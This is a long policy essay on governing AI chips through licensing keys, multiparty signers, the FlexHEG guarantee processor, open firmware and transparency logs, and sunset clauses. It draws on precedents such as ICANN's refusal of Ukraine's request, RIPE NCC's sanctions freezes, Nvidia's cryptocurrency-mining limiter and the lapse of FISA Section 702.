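Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN asking it to cut off Russian domains. According to Digital Watch's *Ukraine asks ICANN to cut Russia off from the domain space*, he asked ICANN to permanently or temporarily revoke .ru, .рф and .su, help revoke the certificates that secure websites under those endings, and shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg.

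ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request on 2 March. Marby (2022) expressed concern for Ukrainians but said ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions. *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (Internetnews.me, 2022) quotes him explaining that ICANN's work on country domains is mainly to check requests from authorised parties in those countries. Globally agreed policies did not allow ICANN to disconnect such domains unilaterally.

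ICANN itself refused Ukraine's request; no volunteer key holder withheld a smart card, and the key ceremonies played no part in the decision. Marby relied on ICANN's limited role and on policies that many countries had accepted, which suggests that a narrow mandate can protect a shared system even when a request has a sympathetic cause. But Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, whereas the United States does, because ICANN is a Californian organisation and both of its key sites are on American soil. Its refusal therefore doesn't show how it would respond to a binding American order.

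RIPE NCC, the Dutch organisation that registers internet addresses in 76 countries, including Russia and Ukraine, has had to deal with orders of that kind. Ukraine announced a similar request to it, and Internetnews.me reports that its board restated its neutrality. However, neutrality did not exempt it from European Union sanctions. In 2012 the Dutch authorities confirmed that sanctions against whole countries did not cover address registration, though financial restrictions on named people and organisations did apply (RIPE NCC, 2022). In 2020 the Dutch foreign ministry confirmed that it considered internet addresses economic resources, so RIPE NCC had to freeze the registrations of anyone under those restrictions.

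RIPE NCC disagreed with the ministry's interpretation, according to CENTR, the association of European domain registries. It complied anyway. A Dutch prosecutor had been pushing for stricter enforcement, and violations could bring fines and up to five years in prison. RIPE NCC's *Dutch Authorities Confirm Internet Number Resources Fall Within Sanctions Exemption* announced some relief in 2023, but the exemption did not end the freezes. Its *Quarterly Sanctions Transparency Report (Q1 2026)* counts 24 confirmed cases on 5 January 2026, with 20 registered in Iran, three in Belarus and one in Russia.

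By that date, RIPE NCC's screening had produced 2,057 alerts, and staff had closed 1,930 without finding an EU sanction that required a freeze. Because the law allows no grace period, RIPE NCC treats a potential match as sanctioned until staff have checked it. It does the same when a customer can't supply the necessary documents. A licence issuer under similar rules might refuse renewals to honest chip owners while it investigated a mistaken match.

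American sanctions also affect RIPE NCC, although they don't bind it. Dutch banks take them into account, which makes it harder for the registry to send invoices and receive payments. A key holder abroad could therefore come under pressure through its bank even if it were legally independent of the US government.

The Dutch government didn't always choose the stricter course. NL Times' *Netherlands ignored EU sanctions to block Russian internet traffic* reports that from September 2022 the European Commission repeatedly asked the Netherlands whether it should block internet providers in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine. The Netherlands eventually decided against it. But the decision belonged to a ministry, and RIPE NCC's neutrality could not have guaranteed that outcome.

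The freezes also do much less damage than a refused chip licence would. A sanctioned organisation can't obtain new addresses or transfer those it has, but it can go on using them, and RIPE NCC does not cancel their registration. RIPE NCC's *Quarterly Sanctions Transparency Report (Q3 2026)* (2026) repeats this policy. The organisation keeps its addresses because a registration continues unless somebody ends it. Chip licences have to be renewed, so a similar freeze would stop the chips if a court treated each renewal as a new economic resource. A law could avoid this by letting issuers renew licences for existing chips while forbidding new sales to the same owner.

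### Who would hold the shares for AI chips

Most licensing proposals for AI chips have a single signer. Petrie's 2024 design gives the key to a regulator, while O'Gara and colleagues give it to a licence provider. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a national regulator or a treaty body, which could deny renewals to chips that fall under new export controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention joint control only for releasing trained AI models, where several parties might have to authorise decryption. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the signer could be a regulator or a "counterparty", meaning the other side of an agreement. A rival state in that role could stop the owner's chips by itself.

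Other proposals include several signers but don't settle who they would be. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends a quorum of independent parties to defend against key theft. It treats the choice of parties as out of scope but gives domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as options. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists multiparty control among the features that chip-producing states could require.

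*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* goes further and assigns the role to governments. A chip could need a licence from any one, a majority or all of a group of governments. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that accepting a licence from any one of several major states has an advantage, because an owner's chips would stop only if all of them refused. With five states, this rule (the first row of the table) makes wrongful refusal almost impossible, but leaves a 41 per cent chance that at least one state licenses chips it shouldn't.

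Letting any one of five states license chips alone might suit a treaty between equals, where each state mainly fears that the others will switch off its industry. It would be useless for American export controls if China were one of the five, since China could license every smuggled chip. Requiring all five signatures would stop the smuggled chips, but it would also let any one government block everyone else's chips. The right threshold depends on which danger the parties want to prevent, and they will have trouble choosing one if they disagree about that.

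Splitting the key among states also gives a company poor protection against its own government. If five states held shares, a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur would have to persuade enough of them to defend its interests, and they might trade away its licences for something else. A court, an industry association or an independent escrow agent might be less willing to bargain, but each would still be subject to the law of the country where it kept its share.

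More recent work treats the choice of key holders as important but does not specify who they should be. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for public participation in governing AI agents, states that whoever holds the licence signing key "is the governance authority". It lists a regulator, an escrow agent or a threshold of stakeholder representatives as possible holders. No published proposal for AI chips appears to name particular institutions, set t and n, and explain why one government could not compel enough of them to produce or block a signature.

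It would also be hard to show afterwards that the holders had used the key only for its intended purpose. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that a signature proves that somebody approved an update, but proving that nobody approved a different one would probably require evidence from every device that contains a signing key. Refusals leave no signature, but holders could publish each request and their answer, and count silence after a deadline as a refusal, so that an owner could at least see who was responsible.

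### The manufacturer outside the quorum

A quorum controls only what its own key signs. If five governments split the licensing key in Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer could still bypass them with a firmware update that replaced or removed the public key the chip uses to check their signatures.

Fixing the public key in the silicon, as in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, prevents the manufacturer from changing the key in chips already sold, but it could still put a different key in the next generation. Buyers would find out when licences from the old quorum failed to work on the new chips, but they might already have paid for the chips by then. A firmware update could also disable a chip that had a valid licence.

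*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a chip designer could abuse its usual authority to sign updates, and concludes that the parties appear to need a way to revoke its key. Revocation is common in cryptographic systems, but somebody must have the power to order it, and the chip must accept that order without the designer's help. If only the designer's key could sign firmware, revoking it would also stop security repairs until the parties authorised a replacement.

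The manufacturer could instead share control of the firmware key. The manufacturer would still write each release, but the chip would accept a release only if the manufacturer and four of the five other holders had signed it. The manufacturer could no longer, on its own, add a shutdown function or replace the licensing key. Urgent repairs would take longer, and any two of the other holders could block them. The holders would also need to see the source code, because they could not tell from a finished firmware file what they were signing.

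## Open firmware and the FlexHEG proposal

Key holders would need to see the source code, which is the text that programmers write before a compiler turns it into machine instructions. If the vendor publishes it, outsiders can see when a new release adds a function. The most ambitious plan to limit governance features this way is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a design for AI chips that rival states could trust because each could inspect it. But FlexHEG chips could receive new rules throughout their lives, and inspection can't prevent a change that the rule-makers announce.

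### The enclosure and the guarantee processor

David Dalrymple, a researcher at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), devised the original FlexHEG concept. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed it into a design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), and ARIA commissioned a three-part follow-up in 2025. The papers address the problem that states might agree to restrain AI development but have no third party they all trust to check compliance. A device attached to each AI chip would do the checking instead.

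Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a smaller chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could read it, encrypt it, sign statements about it or block it. The processor's software would contain the rules it enforces. To enforce a limit on training, for example, the guarantee processors would attach a record of the operations performed so far to any results that chips pass to one another. They would not combine results if the total exceeded the limit.

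The enclosure prevents the owner from bypassing the guarantee processor. One version has a mesh of fine conductors in its walls, so drilling through a wall changes an electrical reading. A battery keeps the sensors working when someone unplugs the machine. If the sensors detect a breach, the device erases its private keys and can also burn fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* keeps this self-destruct system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But the guarantee processor can stop the AI chip's work by blocking its data.

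IBM and Private Machines already sell small cryptographic processors in enclosures with the highest rating under a US government security standard. AI chips give off far more heat than these processors. Petrie and colleagues were also unsure whether even the best enclosures would withstand an attack by a state. They described a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, but did not intend it to meet every security requirement. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that vendors could deploy a version for existing chips in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. If vendors had to build it into new chips, the new chips would take roughly four to eight years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

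A guarantee processor would be an ideal place to hide spying tools, because it would have access to everything its AI chip sends and receives. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the hardware design, the firmware and the rules to be open source, so that each state could check for secret reporting or a hidden means of control. The owner would also review any information before it left the device.

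Readers may miss flaws even in a published design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately introduced subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards. It proposes that experts from rival states design the device together and justify each choice to one another. If they could not cooperate, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two gave the same output. This would stop either bloc from using a back door on its own, but it would also let either one lock the device by supplying a faulty processor.

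### How a rule would change

For rules that bind the owner, the FlexHEG reports describe an update process that would work roughly like this:

1. The rule-makers publish the source code of a new ruleset.
2. The approving parties review it, and enough of them sign it.
3. The owner compiles the code independently to check the signed file, then installs it.
4. The chip's next licence names the new version as the oldest it may run. A chip with an older version stops when its current licence expires, perhaps after three months.

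In an international agreement, states would approve changes. The rules could require signatures from several major powers or from a large majority of all members. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the number of signatures needed could depend on the change. For example, replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while adjusting a setting within an agreed range might need fewer signatures.

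The approvers could also use an update to change who approves later ones. If any three of five states can approve an update, three of them could sign one that removes the other two and lets any two of the remaining three approve future updates. Requiring all five states to sign such a change would prevent this, but only if an ordinary update could not remove that requirement.

### From source code to silicon

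A published file does not show what a particular chip is running. To establish that, an inspector has to complete four steps.

| Step | What it proves | Practicable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source | What the published code does, as far as the reader can tell | Yes, for small programs that the vendor publishes |
| Rebuild the binary | That the vendor's file came from that source | Yes, if the vendor also publishes its build tools and settings |
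| Check the attestation | That the chip reports running that file | Yes, on chips with a trustworthy root of trust |
| Inspect the silicon | That the circuits match the published design | Only on samples of small, open designs |

Small programs are easier to read, which is one reason to put the rules in a separate guarantee processor instead of spreading them through the AI chip's own firmware. Experts can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. Such a proof can show that a location check sends only a signed reply, if the specification requires this, but it can't show that the specification is good.

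The binary is the file of machine instructions that the chip runs. Compiling the same source twice can produce different binaries, because compilers often insert the time or the name of a folder. A reproducible build removes these differences, so an inspector can compile the source and compare the hash of the result with the hash of the vendor's binary, excluding the vendor's signature. These hashes are the same kind of fingerprint used earlier to check network traffic. If they match, the vendor did not add anything to the code after publishing it. A compromised compiler could still insert the same hidden instructions into both binaries, so a careful inspector would repeat the build with an independently produced compiler.

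In the third step, the chip signs a hash of the firmware it has started, and the inspector compares it with the hash of the rebuilt file. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence makes a similar comparison but uses Nvidia's own reference values. If Nvidia published the firmware's source code and made its builds reproducible, owners could calculate those values themselves.

Attestation can fail if someone has physical access to the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an attack that disturbs the voltage as the chip checks a signature, which can make the chip accept unauthorised firmware. Designers can make the attack harder by repeating the check, and FlexHEG's enclosure would keep the attacker away from the circuits.

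A hidden circuit could defeat all these checks by reporting the correct hash while the chip ran something else. To find one, inspectors would have to compare detailed images of the chip with its published design. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices extensively, perhaps using the most expensive imaging on only some of those. If a manufacturer had altered 1,000 devices, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the sample included at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Even if the sample included an altered device, the tests might miss the alteration.

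Sampling therefore gives weak protection against a small batch aimed at one customer. The same proposal would assign devices to customers at random, so someone who altered a batch at the factory could not predict who would receive it. This would protect the company in Kuala Lumpur better than a slightly larger sample, as long as nobody could interfere with the assignment or swap the devices during delivery.

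These inspections cover the guarantee processor, not the much more complex AI chip beside it. Petrie and colleagues prefer a separate processor partly because outsiders could audit it without seeing the AI chip's secret design. With a separate processor, however, a smuggler might obtain AI chips before the factory attached their guarantee processors. Cryptographic pairing would address this by preventing the AI chip from working without its guarantee processor, but inspectors would then have to trust a circuit inside the closed AI chip.

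### What Caliptra opens

Caliptra, a root of trust for data-centre chips, is the best working example of an open component. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced it in 2022, and the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware organisation, hosts the project. Manufacturers build it into a larger chip as a block of circuits. The project publishes Caliptra's specification and circuit design, the permanent code that runs first, and the firmware that runs afterwards.

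An inspector can therefore read Caliptra's code and compile it. Caliptra also provides much of what the third step needs, because it gives the chip a cryptographic identity and signs records of the firmware that the chip starts. The fourth step is harder because the manufacturer has to turn the published circuit design into a physical layout and connect it to its own memory, fuses and other circuits. Outsiders usually cannot see how it does this.

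Caliptra's four founders all design data-centre chips, which gives it an unusually direct route into products. But a company's support for the project doesn't show whether a particular chip contains Caliptra, or which version, so buyers need that information from the manufacturer for each product.

Most of the surrounding chip can remain closed. Caliptra can record the hash of a manufacturer's secret firmware, so an owner can tell that the firmware has changed but not what the new version does. This limit matters for Nvidia's chips, each of which reportedly contains between 10 and 40 small processor cores, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Some of these cores run the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything in the chip, including the memory controllers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends that companies open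 such modules and gives the GPU System Processor as an example. Until Nvidia does so, an open root of trust could correctly identify firmware that is closed and able to slow or stop the chip.

The same report names Caliptra and OpenTitan, another open root of trust, as possible foundations for a guarantee processor. Developers would have to add a lot to either one, because a root of trust mainly checks identity and firmware, while a guarantee processor also has to monitor the AI chip's data and enforce rules. The technical report estimates that designing a suitable open processor would take 10 to 40 person-years.

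### Reading code and replacing it

Owners of a chip with signed firmware may be able to read the code and modify a copy, but the chip will not run that copy without the required signature. Publishing the code therefore does not let them remove a function they dislike, although people often take "open source" to mean that they can change the software on their own machines.

An owner who could install its own firmware would have much stronger protection against the vendor. The Kuala Lumpur company could delete a usage report or a shutdown function and keep working, but a smuggler could delete the location check just as easily. A regulator might still notice the change, because an honest attestation would show it. An expiring licence, however, would be useless if the owner could remove the code that enforces it. Any feature that has to restrain an unwilling owner therefore works only if the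 owner can't install its own firmware.

Such a feature can still prevent anyone from secretly replacing its code. Suppose a vendor signs a special release that makes the Kuala Lumpur company's chips report how busy they are. The company receives what looks like an ordinary update and cannot tell that other customers received a different file. A public log of every signed version would expose the difference.

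The vendor would submit the hash of each release to the log, and chips would refuse any release without proof that the log contains it. To keep these proofs short, the log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Proving that a release is among 1,024 entries takes ten hashes, because each round halves the number of hashes. Altering or deleting an old entry would change the final hash. Web browsers already rely on similar logs to detect improperly issued website certificates.

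The log's operator might show the company one version of the log and everyone else another. To prevent this, several independent witnesses could sign the final hash after checking that no entries had been changed or removed since they last saw the log. The chip would require their signatures too. The company's chips would then reject the special release if the vendor left it out of the log, and if the vendor logged it, other people could see an unexplained entry and ask for its source.

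Requiring a log entry for each release also makes it less important to know everything a vendor has ever signed, which is very hard to prove, because any unlogged release could not run on these chips. The rule would need to be in permanent code. Otherwise an update could remove it, though that update would itself appear in the log.

The log contains hashes, so it shows that a release exists but not what the release does. Owners could refuse any release until someone had rebuilt it from published source. But the source of a security fix may show attackers how to exploit the flaw, and a vendor might reasonably want to withhold it for a few weeks while customers install the update. During that time, owners would have to choose between running code they couldn't read and leaving the flaw unpatched.

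Settings, such as a list of restricted chips that the firmware reads from a server, need the same treatment as code. The log would have to include every version of the list, and the chip would have to reject any list that was not in the log.

### What happens to the data

Reading the firmware shows which information a chip sends, even when the message is encrypted, but not who later receives a copy or why. The published code of TraceTogether and the Fleet Intelligence agent had the same limitation.

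FlexHEG reduces this problem by checking many rules on the device, so the guarantee processor could report only a yes or no. If the chip itself enforced a limit, it might not have to report anything. In Dalrymple's original concept, no authority would know who owned each device or where it was.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives up part of that aim. It argues that early devices would not be secure enough without occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. It also argues that a chip probably could not check every important rule by itself, since a calculation does not reveal malicious intent, for example. These are good technical reasons, but acting on them would bring back records that a government could use for other purposes, and publishing the chip's firmware would not limit that use.

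FlexHEG could also run hidden tests of AI models. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting the test so that only the guarantee processor can read it. The developer could confirm that the only information released is a pass or fail. But, as in a neutral data centre, the regulator could replace a test for knowledge of weapons with one for political opinions, and the developer couldn't tell because both tests would be encrypted.

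### When everyone can see the new rule

Suppose the Kuala Lumpur company's 100,000 chips use FlexHEG to enforce a limit on training. The approving states then publish a new ruleset that blocks every chip in Malaysia. The company reads the source, rebuilds the binary and finds the correct entry in the public log, so it knows exactly what the update will do. But it can't prevent the block, because if it refuses the update, the chips will stop working when their licences expire.

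Petrie and colleagues argue that the rules should be changeable because nobody can predict what AI will require. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations, for example, would gradually allow more capable models as developers found ways to train them with less computation. Updates could also remove rules that had become too strict or no longer served a purpose. This is a strong argument for some flexibility, especially in chips that may remain in use for years.

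The FlexHEG proposal's main safeguard is that several parties must approve each change. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse", but argues that requiring approval from several major states would limit the rules to genuine matters of international security. It adds that the same ruleset would normally apply to everyone, which makes it hard to target one owner.

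Requiring approval from rival states would probably stop a rule that served only one of them, but it is much less reliable when their interests align. Major powers might all want to monitor encrypted services, or to protect their own AI companies from competitors in smaller countries, and the signatures would show only that enough of them supported the rule. Uniform rules don't prevent targeting either, because the rule against chips in Malaysia could be identical on every device in the world and still stop only those in Malaysia.

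In 2026 Gomes already suggested a new use for FlexHEG, as part of a system for governing open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and modify. He wants to make it harder to remove their safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. His proposals include logging training runs and capping the computation available to work without attestation. But he also cites research in which fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised a model's safeguards. A rule that applied only to large training runs would miss such a small job.

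To catch it, the guarantee processor would have to inspect ordinary small-scale work. FlexHEG's designers consider restricting such work largely futile because bad actors can always find some uncontrolled computing power. Gomes made the suggestion openly and nobody has adopted it, so it is not a case of misuse, but it shows that a new purpose can require far more intrusive checks than the original one on the same hardware.

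In Dalrymple's original concept, the rules themselves would restrict later rules, which is a stronger safeguard than approval. For instance, an update could not make chips report to an authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that this safeguard is most likely not feasible in early versions. Designers would need a formal language precise enough to define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch", and permanent firmware that enforced the definitions without errors. Even if they succeeded, the states in charge might choose not to limit themselves.

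A simpler protection is a permanent fallback, a basic ruleset that a chip could return to if it rejected a new one. The fallback might, for example, let the chip work only in small clusters, so the Kuala Lumpur company could keep running modest jobs despite the ban. The permitted cluster size is hard to choose, because clusters that are too large would defeat the limit on training and ones that are too small would hardly help the owner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also warns that nobody could repair a security flaw in the fallback without the owner's cooperation.

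FlexHEG could instead verify what owners do without enforcing rules or forcing updates. The company could keep its old firmware, and its attestations would show that it had. A government could still require the new version as a condition of future sales, much as Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence a condition for foreign neoclouds, but the chips already in Kuala Lumpur would keep working. They would also keep working for a smuggler, who has no reason to answer a regulator's questions.

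## Fixed end dates

Published code lets owners see a new rule coming, but whoever signs the updates can keep adding rules for as long as the feature lasts. A sunset limits that time by setting in advance a date or condition at which the feature, or the authority to use it, ends. Without a sunset, chips can carry a feature for years after it has lost its purpose, as chips built to serve the 2023 US executive order would have done.

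### Five ways to end a chip feature

If firmware can be updated, whoever signs the updates can change an end date written into it. Suppose a vendor promises the company in Kuala Lumpur that the location check in its chips will end on 1 January 2032. The vendor could write that date into the firmware, which would ignore the server's challenges from then on. But the vendor could also sign a new release with a later date, and rollback protection would then prevent the company from going back to the old release.

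A fixed end date requires the chip to have a reliable source for the current date. An AI chip normally gets the date from the server it sits in, which its owner controls, so the owner could end the check early by setting the server's clock past the end date. If the date limited a licence instead, the owner could set the clock back to keep the licence valid. A sealed clock with its own battery would prevent both until the battery failed. Alternatively, the chip could send a random number to a time server, which would sign it together with the current date, but the time server's operator could then keep the check running past its end date by not replying.

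An expiring certificate, which is a signed statement that a key is valid until a certain date, works in a similar way. The location server would need one, and the chip would ignore any server whose certificate had expired. Whoever issues the certificates can extend the check by signing another, without a firmware update that the owner might notice. If the certificate belonged to the chip instead, the server's operator could ignore the expiry date and keep accepting the chip's replies.

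A counter that can only rise needs no calendar. It could count the chip's clock cycles and end the check at a total fixed in the circuits. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, the speed in Petrie's licensing example, five years of continuous work comes to:

1.7 × 10⁹ cycles per second × 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁷ cycles

A chip that ran only half the time would take ten years to reach a limit of five years of operation. The counter must also keep its value when the power is off, which one-way fuses can do. A chip with 60 spare fuses could burn one for each location report it sends. The fuses would last five years with monthly checks but only two months with daily checks, so this counter would limit both how often and for how long the operator can check.

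A fuse can also remove a function altogether. Once it has burned, not even the vendor can restore the circuit it disconnected. The difficulty is deciding who may burn it, because a vendor could delay indefinitely and a smuggler would burn it immediately. The safest trigger is therefore a counter that neither controls. The fuse must also disconnect something the function needs. A location check uses the chip's ordinary network connection and a signing key, and if a fuse destroyed that key, the vendor could write firmware that used another. A fuse works better on functions with their own circuits, such as the security blocks in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

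Finally, a law can set the end date without any change to the chip. The legislature can extend that date, and the vendor can keep the feature after the law expires, just as Nvidia required Fleet Intelligence before any law did.

| Means of ending | What it depends on | Who could extend the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Date in firmware | A trustworthy clock | Whoever signs the firmware |
| Expiring certificate | A trustworthy clock | Whoever issues certificates |
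| Rising counter | Memory that nobody can reset | Whoever signs the firmware, unless the limit is in the silicon |
| One-time fuse | A circuit the function cannot do without | Before it burns, whoever controls the trigger; afterwards, nobody |
| Law alone | Compliance by the vendor and the government | The legislature, or a vendor that keeps the feature voluntarily |

### What happens on the last day

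When a reporting feature ends, the server stops receiving reports and the chips keep working. Under a licensing scheme, chips stop working unless their licences are renewed. If Congress let a licensing agency's authority end on 31 December 2031, the agency could no longer sign renewals, and every chip with a 90-day licence would stop by the end of March. A law meant to free owners would then do them as much damage as sanctions. Chips with a region lock would also stop if the location servers closed.

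To end licensing safely, someone has to give each chip permission to run indefinitely. In Petrie's firmware design, the issuer could sign a final, unlimited licence for each chip before selling it, and leave the licences with an escrow agent. The agent could then release them on the end date even if the issuer had closed or gone bankrupt. But Petrie's firmware rejects licences for an unreasonable number of cycles, so the vendor would have to make an exception for the final licence from the start. The code for that exception would also have to be permanent, or an update could remove it.

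Advance licences would not work with the security blocks, which need a newly signed licence after every restart. Designers could instead add a fuse that permanently bypasses the blocks, or the issuer could publish its private key on the end date so that owners could sign their own licences. Publishing the key requires no change to the chips, but it would unlock every chip that accepts the key, so the vendor would need a separate key for each chip generation.

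Whoever holds the final licences or the key could release them early, which would permanently unlock smuggled chips. Several parties could share control of the release, but enough of them could then delay it by refusing to approve it. Ending the feature safely also requires a plan for its records, since closing Singapore's contact-tracing system did not remove the copy in a police file.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

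Nvidia has already added a restriction to chips for a stated purpose and removed it when the purpose disappeared. Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum rewarded people whose computers performed huge numbers of calculations to secure its records, a process called mining. Graphics cards were good at mining, and miners bought many that Nvidia had designed for video games.

In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Nvidia announced that the RTX 3060, which went on sale on 25 February 2021, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Its driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, would detect the mining calculation and slow it down. Nvidia said it wanted to get the cards to gamers. It also launched a separate line of processors for professional miners in the same announcement, so the limiter helped it split gamers and miners into two markets.

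The limiter failed because of Nvidia's own mistake. In March, a test version of the driver let some cards mine at full speed. Nvidia told TechRadar, in *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, that the driver included code meant for internal development. Withdrawing the driver could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reports that Nvidia therefore made new RTX 3060 cards incompatible with older drivers. He guessed that it did this by burning a fuse or two. The new cards had the same name and labels as the old ones, so buyers could not tell them apart in the shop.

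In May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Wuebbling announced in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. These cards did carry a label. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle*, their firmware also required a minimum driver version, so they could not run on older drivers that had no limiter. Within three months, Nvidia had extended the restriction from one model to four, and it needed nobody else's approval.

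Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022. About a month later, users noticed that Nvidia's latest driver had removed the mining limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested this by mining a related currency, Ethereum Classic, on an RTX 3080 Ti. The card's speed rose from 75 million to more than 103 million calculations a second. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia had not mentioned the change in its release notes. TechPowerUp thought the company wanted to sell off old stock, but PC Gamer found that implausible because mining was no longer profitable even at full speed.

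The restriction ended when its purpose did, but only because Nvidia chose to end it. Nvidia had announced no end date, and owners who did not install the new driver still had the limiter. Nvidia also lost little by removing it, since miners had already found ways around most of it and had almost nothing left to mine. The case is therefore weak evidence that a vendor would give up a restriction that still worked and made money.

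### Section 702 and its renewals

Laws with end dates have a longer record. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone, email and cloud companies. A special court approves the general procedures for up to a year at a time, and the agencies do not need a court order for each target. They have nearly 350,000 targets a year, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). They also collect messages from Americans in contact with those targets.

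In August 2007 Congress passed a forerunner to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that would last 180 days. It expired in February 2008, and Congress enacted Section 702 that July, also with an end date. Every renewal since has set a new end date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The 2024 renewal set it at 20 April 2026.

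As that date approached, President Trump asked for an 18-month extension without changes. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026) reports that the House rejected both that proposal and a five-year extension with revisions in a single night, when about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats. Congress then passed a ten-day extension. On 30 April it added another six weeks, after the House had passed a longer renewal that the Senate would not accept because it included an unrelated ban on a government digital currency.

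The House failed to pass another short extension of Section 702 on 11 June (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the law expired the next day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called this probably the first meaningful lapse in the law's history. The Senate missed the 2024 deadline only briefly.

But collection continued. The court had reportedly approved another year of it in March, and orders already in force outlast the law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), companies must still comply with existing instructions, and the court can hold them in contempt if they don't. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026) puts the end of collection at 17 March 2027, nine months after the law expired. It also cites testimony from the director of national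 intelligence that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in communications collected.

Once the existing Section 702 orders expire, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, unless Congress acts first. By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to renew Section 702 in the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government might also look for another source of authority. In June, the chairs of two Senate committees asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Similarly, if an end date for chip monitoring covered only one of the laws an agency could use, the agency could continue monitoring under another.

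### What the sunset achieved

With an end date, supporters of a power must pass a renewal to keep it, rather than opponents having to pass a repeal to end it. In April 2026, this let a minority of Republicans, voting with most Democrats, block a renewal that the president wanted. Three other surveillance provisions, commonly associated with the Patriot Act, lapsed in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

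The end dates also gave Congress regular occasions to change Section 702, which it used both to restrict the power and to widen it. In 2018 it limited how the FBI could search the collected data. In 2024 it banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, and ordered closer supervision of searches involving politicians, journalists and religious groups. But it also widened the law to cover information about the international drug trade, and let the government demand help from more kinds of company, including many with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

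New limits did not always change what the agencies did. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that from 2018 to 2024 the FBI needed a warrant to read Americans' data in certain criminal investigations, and that it never complied. Democrats had turned against an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026), so the lapse in June does not show that Congress had decided the power was unnecessary.

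Debate also depends on how Congress renews the law. Reform groups object to using the defence bill because members would have no separate vote on requiring warrants. Congress has done this before. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024) notes that the defence act for 2024 was one of the laws that amended the end date.

A sunset would probably help the company in Kuala Lumpur less than Section 702's sunset has helped Americans. The dispute in Congress over Section 702 is mostly about searches of Americans' messages, not about the foreigners whom the agencies target, and the 2024 renewal made more foreigners eligible as targets. Foreign chip owners would likewise have no vote when a chip law came up for renewal, although American vendors who wanted to keep their business might argue for them.

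### Reviews and end dates for AI chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control. This is sensible because chips and training methods change quickly. But a review is a weaker limit than a fixed end date, because the control continues if the reviewers do nothing. A review does avoid an accidental lapse, which matters most for a licensing scheme in which chips would stop working if the scheme lapsed.

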